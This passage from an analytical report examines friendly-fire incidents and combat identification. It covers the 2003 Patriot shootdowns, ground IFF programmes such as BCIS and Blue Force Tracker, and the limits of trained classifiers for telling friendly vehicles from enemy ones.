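The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. It believed that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. FlightGlobal reported similar details from the American investigation, which described newly trained operators watching up to 50 tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The difference matters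 because 10 seconds is barely enough to read the screen, while a minute would allow a second query or a call to the neighbouring battery.

The American and British inquiries also differed in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British explanation is more useful for prevention, because a weapon that is safe only when every transponder works will eventually hit a friendly aircraft. Transponders often fail to answer, and the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

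In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) notes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot. The operator accepted the computer's label. This approval added little protection because the operator had hardly any information beyond what the computer had already used.

### An F-16 attacks a Patriot radar

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The day before, a different Patriot crew had mistaken a friendly jet for this kind of missile.

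The crew had left the battery unattended and on automatic while they took cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. UPI (2003) cited a Washington Post report that they were sheltering from artillery. The Defense Science Board states that the pilot believed the battery was the enemy's. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot "did the right thing".

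The pilot misidentified the battery, but better identification would have solved only part of the problem. The radar lock was dangerous whoever owned the radar, because a Patriot in automatic mode might launch next. Knowing that the battery was American would have given the pilot a reason to try something else before attacking. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, drawing on a history by Lambeth, reports that when a Patriot locked onto other aircrews, they dropped chaff to confuse the radar, manoeuvred hard and called the AWACS to get the battery to break its lock.

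An automated aircraft that treated every radar lock as an attack would endanger its own side's sensors. If both systems in such an encounter were automated, each could classify the other's defensive action as an attack. In this case, the Patriot's radar lock prompted the F-16 pilot to fire a missile, which would have looked like an enemy attack to any other Patriot battery.

### How "ready" became an order to fire

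After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. Hawley, who led a later Army study of these accidents, thinks commanders wanted a second look before firing any missile. The standby setting worked as an interlock, because a launcher on standby could not fire, regardless of how the computer classified a target. But the batteries' computers stayed in automatic mode. The table shows how the two settings combine when the computer finds a target it would engage.

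| Firing mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | The system waits for a person to authorise the shot |
| Automatic | No launch | The system fires unless a person stops it |

While the launchers were on standby, the two modes had the same visible result, so people had no reminder of which mode a battery was in. The difference appeared only when someone brought the launchers to ready.

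Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front detected the track too, and its crew concluded that they were the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

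The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired. Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying one of the jets, radioed that he could see two missiles, and UPI reported that he was dead six seconds later.

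In normal use, getting ready and firing are separate steps, and a person can stop between them. The improvised safeguard had combined these steps, so a phrase the director used to mean "prepare" was in effect an order to fire, given the state of the batteries. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation by a reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, gives a similar account of the order based on other sources.

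The accounts differ on what the radars had detected. According to Central Command's summary, the crews mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley's 2007 report also describes the jet as misclassified, but in 2017 he wrote that radar interference had created a false track where there was no missile. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that destroys its target by direct impact and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. Hawley explains that the seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found White's jet instead.

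If the later account is right, being better at telling jets from missiles would not have been enough, because the computer had never classified the jet as a missile. Even a perfect transponder might not have helped, since its replies would have identified the jet's own track and not the false one. Riggs's sources partly support this account. They said the command centre's screen also showed a second target, labelled unknown.

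Other findings are harder to reconcile. A 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, found that the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", which sounds like semi-automatic mode. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary did not say which. Investigators may never settle the details because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working. The Defense Science Board also found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

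### The false tracks before the war

Riggs had already watched the same battalion struggle with false missile tracks in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly fired on a Navy F/A-18. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

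Patriot units in Jordan had run into similar problems. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper (Douglas, 2003), recorded that units in different countries had not shared information about such anomalies. It also noted that soldiers knew very little about the tables of settings loaded into the computer at start-up or how those settings affected the fight.

Nobody has published a confirmed cause for the false tracks. Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of the Patriot, suggests in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that they could arise when two similar radars in the same operating mode track one target. A radar calculates distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If it picks up the echo of a neighbour's pulse, which left at a different time, it will place an object at the wrong distance.

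Another Patriot crew, about 100 miles to the south, caught the error that night. They saw the label on White's companion jet change from unknown to ballistic missile. Riggs reports that the officers had an order to launch, but they looked more closely at the flight data and held fire. They had more time than the battery near Karbala because they were further from the supposed missile. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's jet saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed that those tracks were friendly aircraft.

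### Why a rare error was enough

The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, which it rounded to a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. With so many friendly aircraft for each enemy missile, even an accurate system will raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose, with invented error rates, that a system correctly labels 99 percent of missiles and wrongly labels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. For each real missile there are 4,000 friendly flights, which produce four false alarms on average. The missile itself produces 0.99 correct alarms. The share of "missiles" that are really friends is therefore

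4 ÷ (4 + 0.99) = 80 percent.

The missile label would be wrong four times out of five, but an operator who knew only that the system correctly identified 99 percent of missiles and 99.9 percent of friendly aircraft would probably expect it to be right.

The result changes little with the method of counting. With the unrounded ratio, the share is 82 percent. UPI reported that Iraq had launched 14 missiles at Kuwait, and that the ones the Patriots ignored were heading for empty ground. Counting all 14 lowers the ratio to about 2,900 to 1 and the share to 75 percent. Flights are also only a rough unit, since many never came near a Patriot and others passed several batteries. The Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions.

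The Patriots' actual record was much better than in this example, but still bad. US units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against missiles and two, or 18 percent, were fratricides. The Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights. For fratricides to make up only 1 percent of engagements, with the same traffic and the same nine missiles, that rate would have to fall to about one in 450,000. No plausible peacetime test programme could show that a system was that reliable, though two accidents are too few to estimate the actual rate precisely.

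Under the firing rule set out earlier in this report, if a target classified as a missile has only a 20 percent chance of being one, shooting makes sense only if letting a real missile through would do more than four times as much harm as hitting a friendly aircraft. That could be true of a ballistic missile with a chemical warhead falling on a crowded base, which commanders feared in 2003. It is much less likely to be true of an anti-radiation missile aimed at a radar. Aircraft normally carry such missiles, and no Iraqi aircraft took off, so a real one was also unlikely. The Tornado's crew died in the war's first days, before anyone could be sure that Iraqi aircraft would stay on the ground, but the Patriot's settings could have been changed as the evidence came in.

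Agreement between batteries is good evidence only if their errors are independent. In the invented example, two independent systems would both mislabel the same friendly flight one time in a million, and fewer than 1 percent of the objects that both called missiles would be friends. But if interference causes the same error in both radars, the second report adds no information and the share of friends stays at 80 percent. The crews near Karbala treated the second battery's report as confirmation, although both batteries had the same type of equipment, which had been producing false tracks for weeks. Scharre similarly argues that identical machines in a fleet of autonomous weapons can all make the same mistake at once, whereas people in the same situation often reach different conclusions.

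### Brittle software and drilled crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the branch had got into this position. He asked, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley's team read the inquiry files, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

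The team traced the problem to the Patriot's design. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the system would fire only in a nuclear war. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where its radar detects many more kinds of object that are harder to tell apart. The brittleness Hawley describes comes from applying fixed criteria even when an object meets them only by accident, as the Tornado did. The jet's path, direction and lack of a transponder reply all met the definition of an anti-radiation missile, and the computer had no category for a friendly jet returning with a broken transponder.

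Brittleness would do less harm if crews had more chances to step in, which Hawley calls "decision leverage points". Patriot crews nominally had several. Operators could call up a track's speed and history, and UPI lists three override commands, one of which destroys a missile already in flight. All of these depend on someone doubting the track's label, and in the F/A-18 case the launch came before anyone had checked. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

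The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. After the 1991 war it had also cut their training and filled key positions with less experienced people. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" in training and concluded that the Patriot was too deadly to give to crews with so little preparation. Hawley calls the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists have also produced it in laboratory experiments.

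Vane's word "boredom" does not describe these crews very well, though. The battery that shot down the Tornado was watching up to 50 tracks, and the battalion involved in the F/A-18 shootdown had seen false missiles for weeks. Their main problem was a busy screen whose alarms they could not sort in time. Training people to stay alert would not fix that. They also needed a way to test an alarm quickly, like the flight data that the battery to the south used before holding its fire.

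In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against using automatic mode. There was also evidence from exercises. UPI describes one in 1988 in which planners jammed radios and IFF. When friendly jets strayed into the missiles' zones, Patriot crews "fired" on them half the time. Once IFF was restored, they did so 6 percent of the time. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots also targeted friendly aircraft in exercises in 2000 and 2002.

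In a simulation presented in 1995, having crews wait 60 seconds before firing reduced fratricide by 86 percent without letting any additional enemies through. Friendly aircraft that strayed from their expected paths did so for between 30 and 79 seconds, while hostile ones did so for at least 90. The result came from one model of aircraft behaviour, and an enemy who knew about the delay might exploit it. A delay also cannot help against ballistic missiles, which may leave no time to wait. But the RAF board's finding that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado supports the case for waiting.

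### What the automation achieved

The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. The Defense Science Board called this "a substantial success". Other sensors had observed eight of the engagements well enough for the board to count them as successes, and it judged the ninth a probable success. The Army's claims from the 1991 war had given good reason to be sceptical, since it first claimed 45 intercepts and later cut the number to 24, while a congressional study found good evidence for four at most. The missiles fired in 2003 were easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991 because they were slower and did not break up in flight. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* adds that the Army did not fully explain why the Patriots had failed to target several other missiles.

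Even Hawley accepts that people could not have done this by hand. A crew that insists on approving every action may be overwhelmed if many missiles arrive at once. An operator who trusts the system too little can also get people killed, and the Patriot's designers had planned for heavy attacks in which too little trust would be the greater danger.

The attacks in 2003 were light, with nine missiles spread over a month, but the Patriots kept the settings meant for heavy attacks. The Defense Science Board therefore wanted more human control. Its report criticised the operating method as "a poor match" to a sky full of friendly aircraft, but did not propose giving up automatic engagement altogether.

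### Whether the tactical director was to blame

The Army's board of inquiry found that there had been enough evidence at the time to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended that the tactical director be reprimanded by a general for failing to do so. Hawley objected that this was hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The investigators already knew the target was a friendly jet, so the clues pointing that way stood out. The director had seen those clues alongside a track that several units had confirmed and that was predicted to hit one of his own batteries.

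The evidence partly supports the board. The battery to the south faced a similar label and an order to fire, but its officers checked the data and refused. Speed data could have exposed the error near Karbala too. But the southern crew had more time, and the board faulted the director specifically for not acting after launch. If UPI's report of six seconds is right, he had perhaps 10 seconds to notice that the launchers had fired without his intending it, doubt the track and send the command to destroy the missiles. Hawley's objection is convincing about those seconds, but less so about the weeks before, when commanders knew about the false tracks and left the batteries in automatic mode.

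Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### What the Army changed

Soon after the Tornado was lost, a British commander told his crews that the Americans had revised their rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement", but the new rules failed within 10 days. After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. There is rarely time to get that approval before a ballistic missile hits, so the order effectively took the Patriots out of the war, although Iraq fired no more missiles. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre describes the loss of trust as "even more catastrophic" than the shootdowns. That seems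 too strong for 2003, when the shootdowns killed three men and the gap in the defences did no harm, but it could have been true against an enemy with missiles left.

The RAF recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. These measures would alert crews to faults like the one the Tornado's crew did not know about. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out both recommendations.

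The Army replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). When it is on, the system cannot fire until an operator explicitly agrees to engage the track, so an order to ready the launchers is no longer also an order to fire. This directly fixes the fault that killed White, provided that crews use the control and have some basis for agreeing or refusing.

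A later Army manual, quoted by Brookings, requires crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce fratricide. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may choose either mode and typically use automatic. This rule would not have protected either victim of the 2003 shootdowns, although it sounds like a response to them. The system had labelled one target an anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile, so the rule would still have allowed automatic mode. A rule that depends on the computer's label cannot guard against errors in that label. Jets and missiles have since been confused in other systems too. In 2024, a US Navy ship mistook a friendly jet for a Houthi missile. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* compares that incident with the Patriot cases.

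The Army also rewrote much of the Patriot's software and tried moving the firing decision from two people in a truck to a larger team at battalion headquarters. It tested both changes in 2006. Hawley's staff found that fratricides like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The unit in the test was badly trained, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the software. Testers also scripted some events to work around the crews' weaknesses, so the test probably understated the problem. According to Hawley, the people who requested the software's release mostly ignored these results.

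Training has improved least. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach them how to question the computer's labels. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. But courses are not much longer, and the Army still routinely reassigns soldiers before they become experts. His team successfully demonstrated a different method, in which experts coached crews through hard cases. Units gained the option of acquiring extra simulators, but the Army mostly left the teaching as it was. The Pentagon's chief tester later found that the Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley reported that the same kinds of incident still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews met a situation they had not trained for.

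## Identification systems for ground combat, from the Gulf War to trained classifiers

In the Gulf War, 61 percent of American friendly-fire incidents were between ground units, and in another 36 percent aircraft fired on forces on the ground, according to GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001). Aircraft had transponders to identify them, but a tank crew usually had to identify a vehicle by its shape in a thermal sight. Such sights are good at detecting vehicles but poor at identifying them, according to *Ministry of Defence* (2002), a report by Britain's National Audit Office.

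The obvious remedy was a version of IFF for the ground, and the United States and Britain spent much of the next two decades looking for one. The main difficulty was the cost of equipping so many vehicles. A radio set adds little to the price of a fighter jet, but putting one in every truck is expensive, and the US Army took more than 2,300 Abrams tanks, 2,200 Bradley fighting vehicles and 20,000 Humvees to the Gulf.

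### Panels, tape and lamps

The Army started with markings it could issue quickly. *Technology continues to combat friendly fire casualties* (Pollachek, 2010) describes the three that the Army and Marine Corps began fitting to vehicles in 1995. A combat identification panel reflects the cold sky, so a gunner looking through a thermal sight sees a cold patch on a warm vehicle. A second kind of panel serves the same purpose for aircraft overhead. The third marking is the Phoenix light, an infrared lamp visible through night-vision goggles but not to the naked eye.

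The markings were cheap. A small Phoenix lamp cost $25, according to StrategyPage (2004). Soldiers also wore four one-inch squares of tape that glowed when seen through night-vision goggles, and each square cost 50 cents.

Each marking works only with the right sensor. Night-vision goggles amplify faint light, including infrared light just beyond the visible range. Tank gunners used thermal sights, which detect heat at much longer wavelengths, so they could not see the lamps. They could see the panels, but in Iraq the panels collected fine dust and stopped working unless crews kept washing them. An enemy with the same goggles or sights can also see the markings. In 1993 the Pentagon conceded that the devices then in use were easy to exploit and did not work at the full range of its weapons, but defended them as a cheap stopgap.

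By 2010 the Army and Marines had fielded more than 80,000 of these markings. Pollachek, writing for the Army office that managed them, reports that they "significantly reduce" mistaken attacks when crews use them properly, but gives no figures. Pollachek also observes that most of the improvement since 1995 came from better sights, not from the panels or lamps.

### A transponder for tanks

The Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS) was the Army's attempt at true identification friend or foe (IFF) for vehicles. According to FAS's *Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS)*, when a gunner used the laser rangefinder, the system automatically sent an encrypted radio query at 38 gigahertz in the direction of the gun sight. A friendly vehicle with a working set sent back an encrypted answer, and the gunner saw or heard "friend". If the answer was invalid or never came, the gunner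 got "unknown" and had to decide by the usual rules. Trucks and other vehicles that did not shoot could carry a cheaper set that only answered queries.

As with aircraft IFF, a vehicle that did not reply was not necessarily an enemy. GAO's *Minimizing Friendly Fire* (1993) warned that a friendly vehicle without an identification set would be in at least as much danger as before. Having a set also did not help a vehicle if the shooter had none.

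Both vehicles in an encounter need the equipment, so partial coverage protects fewer vehicles than it seems to. The Army first planned to buy 1,520 sets, enough for a third of the roughly 4,500 tanks and Bradleys it sent to the Gulf. If those vehicles met at random, both would have had a set in only about 11 percent of encounters (a third of a third). Equipping whole brigades would do better, since vehicles mostly meet others from their own unit, but it would not help when an equipped brigade met an unequipped one.

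BCIS also left out fixed-wing aircraft, which had killed nine of the 35 Americans who died by friendly fire in 1991. The Pentagon had made the Army responsible for identifying ground targets and the Navy responsible for identifying air targets. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (1995) found that the two services were pursuing different technologies without working out how to combine them, so some vehicles and aircraft might need two sets of equipment. An allied country had already demonstrated a ground system that replied in the radio band used by aircraft IFF, but the Army had not considered it.

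The planned purchase grew tenfold within a decade. The last row of the table comes from *Acquisition of the Battlefield Combat Identification System*, an audit by Gimble, Ugone and colleagues at the Pentagon inspector general's office. That row covers the cost of owning the sets until 2025, so its average is not directly comparable with the others.

| Estimate | Sets | Cost | Average per set |
|---|---|---|---|
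| GAO, 1993 | 1,520 | Up to $100 million | Up to $66,000 |
| GAO, 1995 | 6,400 | $250–300 million | $39,000–47,000 |
| Inspector general, 2001 | 16,414 | $918.5 million | $56,000 |

The inspector general recommended that the Army stop production until it could show that the programme was affordable, Inside Defense reported. In December 2001 the Army cancelled BCIS and 16 other programmes to pay for the Objective Force, its plan for a new high-tech army, according to StrategyPage (2001). The Army had spent about $122 million developing BCIS, according to figures in the U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2003). It then planned to build identification into the vehicles of its Future Combat System, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009.

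BCIS ended because protection required a set on nearly everything and the Army had other uses for the money, not because the system failed to recognise friends. FAS reports that the hardware met or exceeded the Army's expectations.

In 1993, GAO had advised waiting in case BCIS did not fit whatever the Army chose for the long term. The Pentagon replied that without an interim system its forces might go ten years or more with no substantial improvement in identifying vehicles. That forecast was accurate. A successor to BCIS, the Battlefield Target Identification Device, was designed to a NATO standard and cost $15,000 to $25,000 a unit. The U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2004) includes money to make it cheaper and to work out how to use radio tags to identify ground units to aircraft. StrategyPage (2013) reported that the armed forces had still not adopted any of the electronic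 devices proposed for ground troops.

### Blue Force Tracker

Blue Force Tracker, the system that did reach the troops, shows where friendly units are rather than identifying a target. Each equipped vehicle has a computer, a satellite antenna and a GPS receiver. It reports its own position over the network, and the computer displays the positions of the others on a map. The Army had put the system in more than 1,200 vehicles, command posts and helicopters for Iraq and Afghanistan. Nextgov's *Friendly fire system hailed* (2003) reported that the first results from Iraq were good enough for the Pentagon to plan an expansion.

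The tracker works differently from IFF, although Nextgov's article treats it as a form of IFF. IFF queries the object in the gunner's sight, while the tracker shows where friends were when they last reported. In a hypothetical case, a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be a kilometre from its symbol if its last report is two minutes old. A gunner looking at a vehicle near that symbol can't tell from the tracker whether it is the friend or an enemy a few hundred metres away. An empty map doesn't prove that no friends are present, because a friend without the equipment never appears on it.

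Lieutenant General James Conway, who commanded the Marine ground forces in the 2003 invasion, told reporters that the tracker showed roughly where units were but did not solve friendly fire. Peck, in *Desert setting tough on combat ID systems*, quotes him calling friendly fire "probably my biggest disappointment of the war". Admiral Edmund Giambastiani, who led the Pentagon's study of the war's lessons, told Congress that the forces had done better "statistically" than in 1991. But he listed preventing fratricide among the capabilities that had fallen short, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking*. The improvement can't be credited to the tracker alone, because the two wars differed in many other ways.

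The tracker is still useful to a commander planning where to send units, though it is much less useful at the moment of firing. Its map of friendly positions helps with coordination, and poor coordination caused more of the historical incidents in the Army's sample than misidentification did.

### The British audits

In 1991 American A-10 attack aircraft destroyed two British Warrior armoured vehicles and killed nine soldiers. In 2002 the National Audit Office found that the Ministry of Defence had spent about £7 million in a decade on research into identification on land, but was spending £396 million on a new IFF system for aircraft, ships and air-defence weapons.

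The auditors had an analysis of army exercises in 1995, which found that 12 percent of all engagements would have been fratricide. The exercises simulated intense ground fighting between equal forces, so the figure may not hold for other kinds of war. The ministry had done little to measure the risk when different services or countries fought together, although it expected most future operations to be of this kind.

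Poor identification can make weapons less useful even when it causes no friendly fire. In Kosovo in 1999, British commanders allowed crews to fire two types of air-defence missile only in self-defence, because the crews could not reliably tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The ministry estimated that a third system, Rapier, would work at 25 percent of its capability under similar restrictions.

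In a follow-up after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the National Audit Office called the ministry's progress in speeding up the work "mixed". Parliament's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* was harsher in May 2007, concluding that the ministry had failed to develop viable solutions despite recommendations in 1992 and 2002. More than half of the ministry's equipment programmes for combat identification had been delayed, postponed or changed in scope within four years. The official in charge had no budget and no authority over the staff. The ministry had also printed 60,000 cards to remind troops about identification and shipped them to Iraq, but failed to hand them out.

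The ministry had waited six years for allies to decide on the target identification system for vehicles. It had a reason to wait, because a set that American forces could not query would not protect British troops from them. But the committee suggested a smaller national programme for ground combat in the meantime, and one of the 2003 incidents supports that idea. On 25 March, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another Challenger 2 outside Basra, killing two soldiers and wounding two. Britain could have fitted its own tanks with equipment to recognise each other without any ally's agreement.

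### Three attacks from the air

On 5 December 2001, an American air controller in southern Afghanistan called for a strike on a Taliban position. The B-52 received the controller's own coordinates instead and dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on a hill held by US Special Forces and their Afghan allies. The bomb killed three Americans and ten Afghans and injured about 40 people. The Washington Post reported in 2002 that the controller had just changed the battery in a GPS receiver. The device showed its own location when it restarted, and the controller mistook this for the target's.

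Comparing the target's coordinates with the caller's position could have caught the error. Nobody had mistaken a friend for an enemy by sight, and better markings would have made no difference because the bomb had no sensor that could have recognised a marking panel.

In the second case, by contrast, the pilots saw the markings but misread them. On 28 March 2003, two A-10s were attacking Iraqi artillery north of Basra when they spotted four British reconnaissance vehicles to the west. The vehicles had orange panels on top, thermal markings and Union flags, and they were in an area the coalition had closed to attack. From about 12,000 feet, the pilots noticed the orange and persuaded themselves that they were looking at orange rocket launchers.

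A ground controller had told the pilots there were no friendly forces in the area, but they had asked only about the Iraqi vehicles further north. One pilot attacked without permission from the ground and then made a second pass. The attack killed Lance-Corporal of Horse Matty Hull. The Public Accounts Committee counts four wounded, though other accounts give five. A British coroner later ruled the killing unlawful.

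BCIS would not have prevented this even if the Army had bought every set it wanted, because the system did not cover fixed-wing aircraft. Edward Leigh, who chaired the committee, complained in Public Finance's *Friendly fire deaths could be avoided* (2007) that American aircraft still had no system for recognising British tanks. His remark about needing a big flag on top is unfair to the troops involved, who had flags. The pilots saw the panels but fitted them into an explanation they had already formed.

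In the third case, the soldiers had markings that the aircraft could not detect. On the night of 9 June 2014, in Zabul province in southern Afghanistan, an American B-1B bomber was supporting US and Afghan troops under fire. Some of the troops had moved to a ridge, and the aircrew and the ground controller mistook their muzzle flashes for the enemy's. The crew looked for the infrared strobes that friendly soldiers wore and reported seeing none there. The bomber dropped two bombs, killing five Americans and one Afghan soldier.

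US Central Command's investigation found that the bomber's targeting pod could not detect infrared strobes and that the aircraft was too far away for night-vision goggles to pick them up. The people involved had therefore been wrong to treat not seeing strobes as evidence that there were none.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the crew thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the flashes come from friends, and believes its sensor would detect a friend's strobe 95 percent of the time. Seeing no strobe should then lower the chance that they are friends to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 1), or about 5 percent, which would justify an attack. But if the sensor can't detect strobes, it will show none whether the people below are friends or enemies. The chance is then still 50 percent, which rules out an attack.

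### What a trained classifier adds

A trained classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to categorise inputs such as photographs, thermal images, radar echoes or radio signals. It is attractive for ground combat mainly because the target needs no equipment. A classifier could recognise a friendly truck that has no transponder, and might also provide positive evidence that a vehicle is hostile, which BCIS could never do. The idea predates modern AI. In 2002 the British ministry was funding research into identifying aircraft by the sound of their engines.

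A classifier usually learns what an object looks like, but that may not show which side the object belongs to. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Syria and Iraq were on opposite sides, and both had Soviet tanks.

Many classifiers have a further weakness when they meet something new. They compute a score for each category and convert the scores into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = e^s(i) ÷ (e^s(1) + e^s(2) + … + e^s(n)),

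where s(i) is the score for category i. The probabilities always add up to 100 percent. Suppose a classifier knows only three categories (enemy tank, friendly tank and truck) and gives an unfamiliar allied tank scores of 5, 2 and 1. The formula turns these into 94 percent for "enemy tank", 5 percent for "friendly tank" and 2 percent for "truck", after rounding. The tank resembled the first category more than the other two, and the classifier had no way to report that it resembled none of them well. BCIS had "unknown" as a built-in answer, but developers have to add one to a classifier of this kind and then test whether it appears when it should.

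### One model in many vehicles

Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst, makes a similar argument in *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He imagines a coalition partner driving a Soviet-era T-72 tank. The model's training data contain T-72s only as enemy vehicles, so it labels the partner's tank hostile with 89 percent confidence. He is more worried about scale. If an army installs the same model in every targeting system, they will all have the same error, and it may spread through a network before anyone can intervene. He points to programmes such as the US Army's TITAN, for which Palantir received a $178.4 million contract in 2024 to build ten prototype vehicles that combine data from many sensors.

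Errors shared by copies of a model need not be more frequent than independent errors, but they happen together. If 100 crews each meet an allied vehicle of a type they don't know, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of misjudging it, they will make five mistakes on average and almost certainly no more than 15. If the crews are replaced with 100 copies of one model, which has a 5 percent chance of having learned the wrong label for that type, the average is still five, but there is a 95 percent chance of no mistakes and a 5 percent chance of 100. Real copies would disagree a little because they would see the vehicle from different angles.

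Ruzic contrasts this with 2003, when he thinks the failure was confined to one Patriot battery. That understates his case, because two batteries reported the same false missile before the F/A-18 was shot down.

He proposes four countermeasures:

- Independent testers should try to make a model fail, and should have the power to block its use.
- Before field trials, a model should pass simulations that include allied and captured vehicles, damaged sensors and lost communications.
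- Contracts should require a record of where the training data came from, and permanent logs of what the model received and produced.
- Commanders in the field should have authority to switch a model off and a rehearsed way of working without it.

The third and fourth have the best support in earlier cases. Investigators of the Black Hawk and Patriot shootdowns lacked recordings that would have settled important questions. After the third Patriot incident, the Air Force found no safer fallback than stopping the batteries from firing without its approval. A quick way to withdraw a faulty model would also exploit the one advantage of a shared error, which is that a single correction can fix every copy in far less time than it takes to retrain 100 crews.

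The testing proposals are reasonable but harder to satisfy. Ruzic answers the objection that they would slow an army down by arguing that weeks of testing would take less time than the months of suspended operations that would follow a fatal error. He doesn't say how many allied vehicles, in how many states of repair, the tests would need to include. His examples are also imaginary, so they show how such an error could happen but not how often it would.

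### How classifiers perform on poor images

*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) measures how well CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text, recognise partly hidden vehicles. The researchers covered increasing portions of the vehicles in images of 18 military types. Models in which only a final layer had been trained to recognise the vehicles lost accuracy sharply once about 35 percent of the vehicle was hidden, while those whose main network had also been retrained did so only after more than 60 percent was hidden.

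Many small gaps spread over the image hurt performance more than one large block of the same total area. This is a problem on the battlefield, where leaves and camouflage netting hide vehicles in the same way. The experiment also showed that two systems with the same underlying model can fail at very different points, so an army can't predict a system's performance from its model's name. However, the experiment concerned vehicle types and did not test whether a model could tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones.

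Results from military users show larger drops. In a 2021 talk covered by Defense One, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a missile in images taken at a slant. When it received images of several missiles taken from almost directly above by a different sensor, it was right about 25 percent of the time but still reported 90 percent confidence.

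Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, the Pentagon's main image-recognition system. In snow, Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 percent. The Air Force and Maven results are old for a fast-moving field, and current models may be far more accurate. The gap between confidence and accuracy matters more for fratricide than average accuracy does. Operators can allow for a system that often reports low confidence, but they can't tell when to distrust one that reports 90 percent confidence in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

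### Advice or decision

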